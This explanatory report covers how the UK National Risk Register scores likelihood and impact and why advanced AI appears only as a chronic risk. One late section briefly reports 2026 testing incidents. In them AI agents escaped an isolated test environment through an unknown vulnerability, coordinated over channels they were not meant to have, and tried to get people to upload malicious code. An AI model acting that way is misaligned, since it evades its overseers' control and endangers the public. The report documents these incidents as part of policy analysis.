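# Advanced AI in national risk registers: what likelihood and impact scores can and cannot say

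## What is a national risk register, and how does it score a danger?

A national risk register is a government's public list of the emergencies that could seriously harm the country, with a judgement on how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Floods, pandemics, blackouts, terrorist attacks and bank failures all go on one list so that emergency planners can compare them. The UK government has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008. The NRR is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), in which departments and intelligence agencies set out the most serious risks facing the country.

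Officials plot each risk in the register as a point on a five-by-five chart, called a risk grid or risk matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Advanced AI has no point of its own on the UK grid. Whether it could have one depends on what the points mean and how officials place them.

Before 2019 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, kept two assessments. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years, and the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) covered wider security risks, including those abroad, over twenty years. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) merged them, which let officials compare a terrorist attack directly with a flood for the first time. The twenty-year view moved to an annex of papers on future trends.

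The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), which covers 89 risks, was the first public edition to share the structure and method of the classified assessment, though it left out a few details that officials thought too sensitive. The *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) began to draw on what the government calls a dynamic process, in which departments reassess risks more often than the old two-year cycle required. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July 2026. A short companion for newcomers, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), gives the total as 95, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

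### What planners use it for

The government writes the register for professional emergency planners, businesses, charities and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, rather than for the general public. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers. Each forum uses the national list to write a community risk register for its own area. Wales has four forums, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own equivalents. Local registers also use the national scoring. For instance, the grid in Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025) has the same five likelihood bands as the national one. Forums and departments then use the assessment to write response plans and build the capacity to respond and recover, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

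Planners prepare for the consequences that many risks share, because very different emergencies leave people needing the same things, such as hospital beds, shelter, clean water and backup power. Writing a separate plan for each of 95 risks would be wasteful. The Cabinet Office illustrated this approach in 2019 with made-up numbers. Suppose a bad industrial accident causes 200 casualties, a terrorist attack 400, public disorder 50 and a flood 1,000. The planning assumption for mass casualties is then the largest figure, 1,000. Services that can cope with 1,000 casualties can also cope with the other three emergencies, and they have some chance of coping with one that nobody thought to list.

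For that purpose the list only has to be representative, and the government has never claimed that it is complete. The exact position of a risk doesn't matter very much either. In the foreword to the 2019 assessment, Madeleine Alessandri, then deputy national security adviser, and Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, asked readers to focus more on planning for the risks than on where each one falls on the grid. Position still has some effect on planning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released an annex on method, apparently from the same 2019 assessment, in which officials sort the grid by colour. Red risks are likely to need a plan of their own, while planners can treat other risks more generically.

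### How a risk gets onto the list

Every risk has an owner, the department or agency responsible for assessing it. In 2019 the Department of Health and Social Care owned the risk of pandemic influenza, and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs owned the risk of animal disease outbreaks. A department that wants to add a risk submits a written case with its sources, and a cross-government steering group discusses it.

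The annex that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released gives the conditions a scenario then had to meet for entry. The scenario had to be a civil emergency in law or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security, and it had to do enough harm to pose a major challenge to responders. It also had to be a credible possibility within two years. That generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year or, for a hostile act, credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability and that the UK was vulnerable. (The annex misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%.)

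Proposals that fell short went onto a list of "risks under review". Officials left out some risks because they judged that the impact would not stretch central government, or that a more likely risk already covered similar consequences. They left out others because there was too little evidence to assess them, so a risk's absence from the NSRA did not necessarily mean that officials thought it was small.

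Since the 2022 assessment, a risk must also be acute. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, community, way of life or national security, such as climate change or the spread of antibiotic resistance. The government now assesses chronic risks, including AI, separately and does not place them on the grid.

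### The scenario

"Flooding" is too broad to be given a single likelihood, since it covers everything from a wet cellar to a submerged city. The owner therefore first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk once highly unlikely variations have been discounted. The scenario is not a forecast. Using one for every risk is meant to stop people comparing the best case of one danger with the worst case of another. The owner is supposed to build it from intelligence reports, datasets and historical precedent, with help from scientific advisers, industry and academics.

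Every later score applies only to the scenario, which gives the owner a good deal of influence. A harsher scenario scores higher on impact but lower on likelihood, so the same danger can end up in quite different boxes depending on what the owner considers plausible. The 2023 method chapter doesn't give owners a probability threshold below which they should discount a variation of the scenario.

The Cabinet Office conceded a related problem in 2019. A foot-and-mouth outbreak on the scale of the scenario may be improbable, while an outbreak of some exotic animal disease is much more likely, so a single scenario can hide the combined risk. Where variants would do very different damage or need very different plans, the government plots several of them, which is why coastal, river and surface-water flooding have separate entries. Officials note which risks share a cause and which would make each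 other worse, but the annex describes an assessment of single events, with no score for several happening at once.

### Likelihood

The likelihood score, from 1 to 5, represents the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed number of years, called the assessment period. The table shows the bands that the UK government published in 2023, alongside two of the impact measures.

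| Score | Chance of the scenario within the assessment period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The top band starts as low as 25% because the government regards everything in the NSRA as fairly unlikely. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the likelihood. A risk scored 3 is about five times as likely as one scored 2. A linear scale could not show a one-in-a-thousand nuclear accident and a one-in-three cyber attack legibly on the same chart.

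The assessment period is five years for accidents, natural hazards and other risks that involve no hostile intent, and two years for malicious ones. The UK government explains in its 2026 guide that this is because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The distinction is sensible, but it means that the same likelihood percentage can represent different annual chances. If the chance is the same every year, 5% over five years is about 1% a year, while 5% over two years is about 2.5% a year. A hostile act rated at 5% should therefore be expected about two and a half times as often as a storm with the same rating.

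Officials also reach the percentage differently for hostile acts. For a storm or an industrial accident, the owner can use records of past events, models and expert analysis. Most hostile acts have no such record, so assessors weigh whether anyone intends to attack, whether they are capable of it and how vulnerable the target is. According to an older paper on method from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a government body that assesses terrorist threats, agreed the intent and capability scores for each threat, and the Centre for Cyber Assessments did so for cyber risks. Assessors then turn the three judgements into one percentage using a yardstick from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a standard set of phrases that UK intelligence analysts tie to ranges of probability.

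The yardstick's seven phrases don't match the five likelihood scores well. Five of the phrases, from "unlikely" (25–35%) up to "almost certain", fall within score 5. "Highly unlikely" (5–25%) matches score 4. "Remote chance" (0–5%) covers scores 1, 2 and 3, although a score of 3 can mean one chance in thirty and a score of 1 can mean one in a thousand. The 2023 chapter has no rule for dividing a "remote chance" among those three scores.

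The Cabinet Office said in 2019 that malicious risks tend to cluster on the right-hand, more likely side of the grid because of how intelligence assessment works. It added that officials typically have less confidence in those scores than in the scores for hazards with a long history.

### Impact

For impact the owner works through a spreadsheet of indicators and gives each a score from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The indicators belong to seven dimensions:

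- human welfare, which takes in deaths, injuries, illness, evacuation and shelter
- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services, from transport, energy and water to schools and hospitals
- the economy
- the environment
- security, meaning the police, armed forces, borders and courts
- international effects, such as damage to the UK's foreign relations

After Covid-19, the UK government added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services. The scores mainly measure harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

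The impact scale is also logarithmic. From one band to the next, deaths rise by a factor of five and money by a factor of ten. Score 5 has no upper limit, so an event that killed 1,100 people would get the same 5 for deaths as an influenza pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands, a toll the 2019 assessment considered possible.

The UK government's 2023 and 2026 documents give no formula for combining the seven dimension scores into one. Officials previously took the mean of five scores, according to the government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015). The government wrote in 2023 only that the scores "are then combined", and its 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. These descriptions can both be true, since a rule that gives more weight to the highest scores still combines them.

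A plain average, however, is very hard to reconcile with the grid. Seven scores that average 4.5, and so round up to 5, must total at least 31.5 out of a possible 35. The 2026 grid gives the failure of water supplies an impact of 5, yet losing drinking water is unlikely to do near-maximal damage to foreign relations and the armed forces as well as to everything else. The entry's history is further evidence against an average. In 2023 its impact was 1. The government attributes the rise to new analysis that found far worse effects on essential services, but a change in one of seven dimensions could raise a plain average by at most five-sevenths of a point. Perhaps the scenario also grew in other respects, or officials rescale the result in some way they have not described in either place. Still, the 2026 wording, under which the worst consequences dominate the score, fits the published scores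 much better than an average does.

### From two scores to a point on the grid

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the figures before any risk goes on the grid. They fill gaps in the evidence, flag uncertainty and resolve inconsistent scores. In the round behind the 2023 register, they worked in groups, some organised by type of risk, such as cyber, and others by type of impact, such as harm to the environment. One group looked only at effects on vulnerable people. That round drew on about 25,000 pieces of data and the views of hundreds of experts. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the risk assessment method.

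Officials also rate their confidence in each likelihood and impact score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the assessment. On a risk's own page in the register, this rating appears as uncertainty lines extending from the plotted dot, which show how far off the scores might be. The overview grid, which most readers will look at, leaves out these lines and shows each risk as a number in a box, so readers cannot tell a well-documented hazard from a guess there.

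To protect sensitive details, the government merges some risks into groups and plots each group on the overview grid at the average of its members' scores. In 2023 "cyber attacks on infrastructure" was a single entry, at moderate impact and a 5–25% likelihood, although the register has separate pages for attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and civil nuclear sites. Because the scale is logarithmic, the average score can understate the average harm. Suppose a group contains one scenario that kills 5 people (score 1) and another that kills 1,500 (score 5). The average score is 3, which stands for 41 to 200 deaths, but the average toll is about 750, which would score 4. Grouping can therefore make the worst risks in a group look milder than they are.

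### A pandemic, step by step

The pandemic entry in the 2026 register illustrates all of this. Its scenario is "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. In the reasonable worst case, up to half the population develops symptoms. The UK government adds in its guide that the true share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen.

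A natural outbreak is not deliberate, so officials assess its likelihood over five years. They put it at 5–25%, a score of 4. If the chance is constant from year to year, a pandemic of this severity would happen between once a century and once every eighteen years on average, a very wide range for a single score.

The impact score is 5, catastrophic. Half the country's population of about 69 million is some 35 million people. If one in a thousand of them died, there would be 35,000 deaths, 35 times the threshold for the top band for deaths. With that many deaths and a load on health and social care that the government expects to last several years, no plausible way of combining the seven dimensions would lower the score much. Disease X therefore goes in the top row, one column from the right-hand edge, in the same box as the failure of water supplies.

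The planning advice that follows is mostly generic. Businesses should prepare for long staff absences and broken supply chains, and charities for helping with vaccination and care at home. The advice is generic partly because of the experience of Covid-19. Before the pandemic, the government based its scenario on an influenza-like illness and assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads through the air. The 2019 assessment listed emerging infectious diseases separately and named influenza as the most severe non-malicious risk. After Covid-19, officials rewrote the scenario to cover a broader range of diseases.

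## What have the UK registers said about AI?

The UK government published no likelihood score, impact score or reasonable worst-case scenario for AI in the 2023, 2025 or 2026 edition of the National Risk Register. Criticism that it reduced AI to a single point on a grid is therefore mistaken.

News coverage can give the mistaken impression that AI has its own place on the register's risk grid. AlterNet, an American news site, put the rise of AI among the gravest threats in the 2023 edition, beside "nuclear miscalculation". A nuclear miscalculation between other countries is on the grid, but AI came up only in the accompanying text. *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems in New National Risk Register* (IBTimes UK, 2026) listed that year's additions under the heading "New AI and Cyber Risks Added", but the entries were cyber attacks, a large IT outage and interference in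 elections.

### From half a page to one line

The 2020 edition was the last to include chronic risks. Officials then removed them from the classified NSRA, so the public register had to drop them too. In the next edition, published in August 2023, long-term dangers could be discussed only in the text around the grid.

In the foreword to the 2023 register, the UK government wrote that technologies such as AI "are transforming our world" and bring opportunities "but also a number of risks". The main text has about half a page on AI, where the government wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". It also mentioned a planned central function for monitoring AI risks and the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park that November.

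Timing probably partly explains AI's absence from the grid. Officials finished the full assessment behind the 2023 register in autumn 2022, according to the Cabinet Office, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Officials had therefore settled the scores before most of the public debate about advanced AI began, but they could still add to the text.

People described AI's status in different ways even then. The University of Sheffield wrote in *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review led by University of Sheffield engineer* that the new register "separates out chronic risks - including artificial intelligence and climate change". The engineer was Joan Cordiner, who led the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method. Officials had been less definite in the register itself, where they described AI as spanning both the acute and chronic categories.

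What the UK government said about AI changed very little in January 2025. It listed eleven changes since 2023, including a higher likelihood for disruption to oil trade routes and new scenarios for cyber attacks on health and transport, but didn't mention AI in any of them. It kept the sentence about AI "spanning chronic and acute risks", and said that advances in AI could increase harmful misinformation and, if the country handled them badly, reduce its economic competitiveness. Neither is a discrete event that emergency services could respond to, so the government said AI posed acute risks without giving an example of one.

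The new material on AI in 2025 was one line in a table of 26 "drivers" of chronic risk, grouped under seven themes. The line, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", is one of five under technology and cybersecurity, alongside changing cyber threats, end-to-end encryption, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies. The table has no scores or ranking, so readers could not tell whether officials worried about AI more or less than about skills shortages, which it also lists.

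The analysis behind the table was classified at the time. The government published a version in July 2025 as the *Chronic risks analysis*, a separate assessment of medium- and long-term risks.

### The question about loss of control

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios of AI loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. This looks more like a register entry than other AI dangers do, because it could begin as an identifiable event and need an emergency response.

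Dan Jarvis, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), answered for the government five days later, on 25 February. He wrote that the government keeps all the register's risks under review so that they remain the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, but he didn't say yes or no. He added that the 2025 register refers to the challenges of AI "as a chronic risk" and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers them too. He also pointed to an AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which he said covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios.

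In this answer, Jarvis described the 2025 text as treating AI as a chronic risk, which is true of the table but leaves out the half of the sentence about acute risks. He also confirmed that the government already had loss-of-control scenarios, so the lack of a scenario can't by itself explain the gap on the grid. The scenarios in the science department's register may be too loosely defined to score, or may have no agreed likelihood, but Jarvis gave neither reason.

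The classified NSRA could contain an AI entry that officials leave out of the public version, as they do with some sensitive conflict scenarios, but nothing in Jarvis's answer suggests that it does.

### The July 2026 edition

The 2026 register came out less than five months later without a loss-of-control entry. In its guide to the new edition, the UK government gave climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as three examples of chronic risks. It did not repeat there that AI spans both categories. Over three editions, AI had gone from something officials were examining to a standard example of a chronic risk.

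The guide does allow AI to affect the grid indirectly. At every update, each risk owner must produce evidence on how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. The government also said that it monitors how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the listed risks. It gave the example of cyber attacks, where AI can automate their launch, make them faster and more efficient, and lower the barrier to carrying them out.

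AI would affect the likelihood score mainly through attackers' capability, one of the three things assessors weigh for a hostile act. If AI tools let less skilled people mount an attack that used to need experts, more of the people who intend to attack would be able to. The percentage should then rise, and the score would rise too if the percentage crosses into a higher band.

The grouped entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure stayed at moderate impact and 5–25% likelihood in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 registers, while AI systems improved a great deal. *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan, cited tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At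 that rate, the length would have grown about twelvefold in the 18 months between the January 2025 and July 2026 registers.

The score may still be right. The likelihood of a national emergency does not rise in proportion to the length of task a model can work through, and defenders can use the same models. The entry is also an average of several different attacks. But the band is so wide that the chance of an attack within the two-year assessment period could have risen fourfold, from 6% to 24%, and the score would still be 4. A reader can't tell from the grid whether AI has so far made a small or a large difference to this risk.

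### The seven additions

The government added seven risks to the register in 2026 and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. Ministers set out the changes in a Cabinet Office press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), published alongside the new register. The table lists the seven risks as they appear in the guide, with the reason officials gave there for each and any document in which the government connected the risk with AI.

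| New risk in 2026 | Reason in the guide | Connected with AI in |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | lessons from reported attacks on the water sector | press release |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | dependence on technology that has weaknesses | guide and press release |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | dependence on technology that has weaknesses | guide |
| Digital resilience failure | the global IT outage of July 2024 | guide |
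| Interference in democracy | a new and emerging threat | neither |
| Major disruption to the criminal justice system | sudden strain on essential services | neither |
| Accidental damage to the national gas transmission network | sudden strain on essential services | neither |

In the press release, the Cabinet Office linked three of the additions to AI: the cyber attacks on police, water and data systems. It said they came "amid a rapid increase" in how sophisticated and widespread AI is, a loose link that doesn't commit ministers to AI being the cause. In the guide, the government put three additions under the heading "technology and AI", but the problem it described there was that people have come to rely on vulnerable systems. Only the cyber attack on data infrastructure is linked to AI in both documents.

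The two lists also differ by one item, because the guide's seven do not include the attack on police systems. Seven does seem to be the right total, since the 2025 register covered 89 risks, and removing Russian gas and adding seven gives the guide's 95. The guide may therefore list the attack on police systems as disruption to the criminal justice system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* is consistent with that, as it reports that the effects of an attack on the police include compromised investigations and prosecutions.

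Infosecurity Magazine also reported the scenarios and scores. In the data scenario, attackers break into one or more colocation data centres, where many companies keep their servers, and steal customer records and other information. Restoring the information could take years. In the water scenario, a hostile actor installs destructive software on the systems that run a water company's equipment, so the company can no longer see or control what its plant is doing. Recovery could take several months. All three cyber attacks were given a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths. As the magazine describes the water scenario, the danger comes from a hostile person or group, and AI would matter only as a tool that helps them.

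The digital resilience failure has no attacker and is modelled on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government's assessment runs from a 1% chance to more than 25%, and from moderate impact to catastrophic. The guide's overview grid shows only a single number in the middle of that range, in the box for significant impact and 5–25% likelihood. Officials would presumably need even longer uncertainty lines for an AI emergency that has never happened than for this kind of failure, which happened two years earlier.

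### What ministers told Parliament in July

On the day the register came out, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told MPs in the Annual Resilience Statement that the speed of climate change and of AI's evolution demanded attention. In the accompanying press release, he said AI "offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks against us", along with huge opportunities for the economy and for security.

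He announced general measures that would help in many emergencies. The government would run a national campaign to prepare households for severe weather, cyber attacks and the loss of power, water or phone signal. It would consult on a larger role for regional mayors, and in 2027 it would hold the biggest home defence exercise in decades. The exercise will test how the government copes with hybrid attacks on the UK, though officials are keeping the exact scenario secret.

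The Cabinet Office also published a progress report that day, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). For the months ahead, it discussed heatwaves, wildfires, the El Niño weather pattern and energy prices. It covered AI in a section on longer-term challenges, which described "large, overlapping risks to the UK's economy, jobs, and social trust". The examples were a sharp rise in serious cyber attacks on business supply chains and the spread of fake news through deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The Cabinet Office said both were already happening, so AI's placement in that section has more to do with its label as a chronic risk than with when the harm arrives.

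### After the register came out

By the time Narayan made his statement on 7 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported cases over the summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took serious actions that their operators had not intended. In one case, agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. Some agents tried to get people to act in the real world, for example by uploading malicious code onto the internet.

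Narayan asked MPs to see these incidents in context. All of them arose in testing or development, sometimes after testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and he said existing good practice "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". But he added that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If both statements are right, safety depended mostly on the people running the agents, and meeting those standards gave the organisations little protection.

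He didn't mention the National Risk Register, but he said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a "UK Government agentic AI incident response capability". Emergency planners normally build that kind of capability around the register's scenarios, but the public version has no entry for the emergency this one is meant to handle.

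On 12 October the government went further in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers said they would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets duties for operators of essential services, to cover risks from AI. They described one of these risks, loss of control, as autonomous systems evading human oversight. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute had started work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind "could play out quicker and wider" than those that governments are set up to handle. The government also planned to look at ways of reporting near misses. It is planning for such incidents as an acute risk, though it does not call them one.

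In early December the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction from the technology*. Later that week an interviewer asked Narayan, the AI minister, about an expert who said that the possibility of human extinction kept her awake at night, and he replied that he was "incredibly worried about it". He then said that he worried about "the imminent risks of today" and about "the most chronic risk", by which he meant that Britain would depend on AI companies based elsewhere.

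None of these announcements put AI on the grid. By the end of 2026 ministers were speaking publicly about losing control of AI systems, but the register still had no scenario for loss of control.

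## Why did the UK take chronic risks off the grid, and what does it use instead?

In 2022 the UK government removed chronic risks, the category in which it now puts AI, from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). It did so during what it called the most substantial review since the NSRA began. Both the Royal Academy of Engineering, which examined the scoring method at the Cabinet Office's request, and a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning contributed. Only the Academy recommended assessing chronic risks separately, while the Lords committee wanted the NSRA itself to look further ahead.

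### The trouble with scoring slow risks

The grid in the 2020 register had 38 numbered entries, which still included antimicrobial resistance and three forms of serious and organised crime alongside floods and terrorist attacks. Climate change had no numbered entry of its own. Likelihood meant the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario would occur in the next year. This definition suits a flood, but bacteria are already becoming resistant to antibiotics, so officials presumably had to choose a level of harm and estimate the chance that the country would reach it within twelve months. They rated the impact of antimicrobial resistance at the third of five levels, which they illustrated with a death toll of 41 to 200.

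The impact score of a slow harm also depends on how many years of it officials count. Suppose a chronic problem kills 150 people every year. On the scale published in 2023, one year of deaths scores 3, five years (750) scores 4 and ten years (1,500) scores 5. The counting period matters much less for an event that ends, such as a flood.

### What the Academy recommended

The Royal Academy of Engineering studied the 2019 version of the NSRA, which covered more than 130 risks. It compiled 17 case studies of how other organisations deal with uncertainty, such as Shell's long-range energy scenarios. It also consulted people who produce and use the NSRA, some of whom said that weighing different risks against each other was like "comparing apples and oranges". The Academy noted that chronic risks could confuse local planners. It concluded that officials would struggle to write a reasonable worst-case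 scenario, or to quantify the impact, for a risk that does not normally occur as an event.

The second of its 13 recommendations was that the NSRA "should primarily focus on acute risks" and that the government should assess chronic risks through "a separate but linked process". The decision to take chronic risks off the grid therefore followed outside advice.

The Academy made other recommendations, however, and some would have made the grid better suited to a risk like AI. It recommended that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials can't assess it with much confidence for every risk. It wanted a range of scenarios for each risk and a better system for spotting emerging risks. Its last recommendation, which it called more radical, was to test a grid with preparedness in place of likelihood, so that officials would assess how bad an emergency could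 be and how ready the country was for it. The government separated out the chronic risks but kept the likelihood axis. On the Academy's alternative grid, the lack of an agreed probability would have been a much weaker reason for leaving out an AI emergency.

The public had little chance to debate this beforehand. According to the University of Sheffield (2023), the Academy published its report on 21 April 2023, months after officials had finished an NSRA without chronic risks.

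### What the House of Lords committee recommended

The Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. It had heard from 85 witnesses, taken evidence on AI as one of its case studies and read a restricted version of the NSRA.

Its main complaint about long-term risks was that the NSRA looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessment, defended the short period, saying that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short time and were less sure which direction it would take over a longer one. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

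Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, said that a risk can go from unlikely to likely very fast, and that officials who overlook that speed have "a significant blind spot". They wanted the government to assess this speed, which they called the risk's velocity, alongside the risk itself. Several of the committee's witnesses made similar points about technology.

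The committee also doubted the likelihood scores, saying that estimates for some risks are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. In the middle of the likelihood scale, the top of each band is only five times the bottom, so a tenfold uncertainty there covers at least two of the five scores and often three.

Covid-19 had just shown how wrong the impact figures could be. In the 2017 register, officials had put the toll from an emerging infectious disease, the category that included new coronaviruses, at up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with Covid-19 as the cause. That total fell within the officials' range for pandemic influenza, 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. The committee concluded that the grid "may be misleading and lead to a false sense of confidence".

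The committee recommended assessing risks over five years instead of two, reassessing them every year, and looking more often at those that change quickly. Chronic risks, along with very unlikely ones and the most serious ones, "should also be accompanied by a long-term assessment of 15 years". The committee did not ask the government to take chronic risks out of the NSRA. It listed the 15-year assessment among its changes to the NSRA, and an additional assessment makes sense only if the risk still has an ordinary one.

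The committee also wanted officials to group risks by the kind of management they need, using a system by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. One of his classes covers dangers such as climate change, whose likelihood and impact are high and fairly well understood but whose damage is delayed, so people worry too little. Another covers dangers whose likelihood and impact are both highly uncertain. Advanced AI seems to fit the second class much better, but the government, which divides risks into acute and chronic, groups it with climate change.

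In the *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2023), held on 12 January 2023, one committee member said he had joined the committee hoping it would deal with extreme risks from new technologies such as AI. Instead, he said, he found that people had rarely been thinking more than two years ahead, and that the system was "completely deficient" at assessing and planning for long-term risks. Officials had already finished the new NSRA by then.

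### How the government replied

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (17 March 2022), the UK government agreed in principle with the committee's proposals for the NSRA and accepted many of them. It said it would assess some risks over periods of up to five years, but not malicious ones, because the uncertainty became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". It would also include several scenarios for a risk if the variants needed different responses.

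Ministers promised to deal with chronic risks "separately from acute risks within the NSRA", using a method suited to them. They did not commit to the fifteen-year assessment, but they announced a project by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and long-term planning, to study how trends such as an ageing population and the use of digital technology might affect the country's risks.

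The words "within the NSRA" describe a separate chapter of the same assessment, but the government ended up leaving chronic risks out of the NSRA behind the August 2023 register altogether. It said it was still setting up a new process to identify and assess them. It published the result, the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA), on 8 July 2025. For nearly two years after the 2023 register, the public therefore had neither scores nor a full assessment for these risks, although the government said its ordinary policy work on them continued.

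In its resilience action plan, the UK government wrote that a lead department plans for each risk in the NSRA. Removing chronic risks from the NSRA therefore also removed them from this commitment, though departments can still plan for them and have policies on climate change and antibiotic resistance.

### The government's two reasons

In the 2023 register, the UK government explained that it had left out chronic risks to make the register more usable for resilience practitioners, who plan for and respond to emergencies. This matches what the Academy heard about confusion among local planners. A fire service can't prepare for the decline of biodiversity in the same way that it can prepare for a chemical leak. Usability is a good reason to give local planners a shorter list, but it doesn't explain why central government should stop scoring chronic risks for its own purposes.

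The UK government's reason, given in the CRA, was that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective. The example of 150 deaths a year shows why an enduring harm is awkward to score. A systemic harm, one that spreads through many connected parts of society, is awkward because officials have to decide where it stops. If AI leads to more fraud, for instance, they could count the losses under AI, under fraud or under both.

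That reasonably explains why fraud or job losses caused by AI would be hard to plot as a single point. It is less convincing as a general rule, because officials score pandemics, which also spread through almost every part of society and have effects that last for years. They also wrote that probabilistic methods were "less effective", which is a weaker claim than that nobody can score a chronic risk.

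Neither reason is specific to AI, and a danger labelled chronic can still appear on the grid. The CRA lists terrorism, cyber threats, animal diseases and plant pests as long-term problems, and the register also has scored scenarios for all of them, such as an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, but AI has only the chronic entry.

### How officials made the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the new method together. They drew on "futures" techniques, which are structured ways of thinking through how the world might develop without trying to predict which version will happen. The work had four steps:

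1. Officials chose 26 risks by consulting people inside and outside government.
2. They reviewed the literature on each risk and asked academics and other departments to challenge their reading of it. This evidence supplied most of the account of how things stand now.
3. To look ahead, they used scenarios that the government already had and ran workshops where it had none.
4. They mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

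Each published entry contains a definition of the risk, a summary of the current evidence, example vulnerabilities, example mitigations and the additional benefits of taking action. It also has a section on the future, split into short-term trajectories and longer-term uncertainties, and a diagram of connections to other risks. Only 25 of the 26 risks have an entry, because the government was still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message.

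No field records a likelihood or an impact score. Officials cautioned that the mitigations might not represent current government policy. They described the analysis as a snapshot and said they planned a new one before the end of this Parliament, which can run until mid-2029. The AI entry could therefore stand unchanged for four years, while departments reassess the acute risks on the grid as needed. This is almost the opposite of what the Lords committee wanted for fast-moving risks.

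### What the AI entry covers

Officials focused the AI entry on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They wrote in the definition that rapid advances pose lasting challenges, "including outpacing safety measures, misuse, and potential disruptions to society and the economy".

Officials named three drivers of progress: breakthroughs in machine learning, more computing power and access to huge datasets. They highlighted a figure that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would multiply it by 8 to 16 every year. That figure came from a government review published in 2023, two years before the CRA. The abilities they listed were also a little dated for July 2025: generating content, passing exams and making images from text prompts. By then, developers had AI agents that could write and run software with little help.

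Some of the harms officials described come from flaws in the systems, such as biased training data that leads to unfair decisions, or deliberately corrupted data. Others come from misuse, including disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material. Officials thought that frontier AI might do more to help workers than to replace them, but that automating cognitive tasks could still disrupt industries and reduce income tax receipts. They also raised concerns about privacy, copyright, global inequality and energy use.

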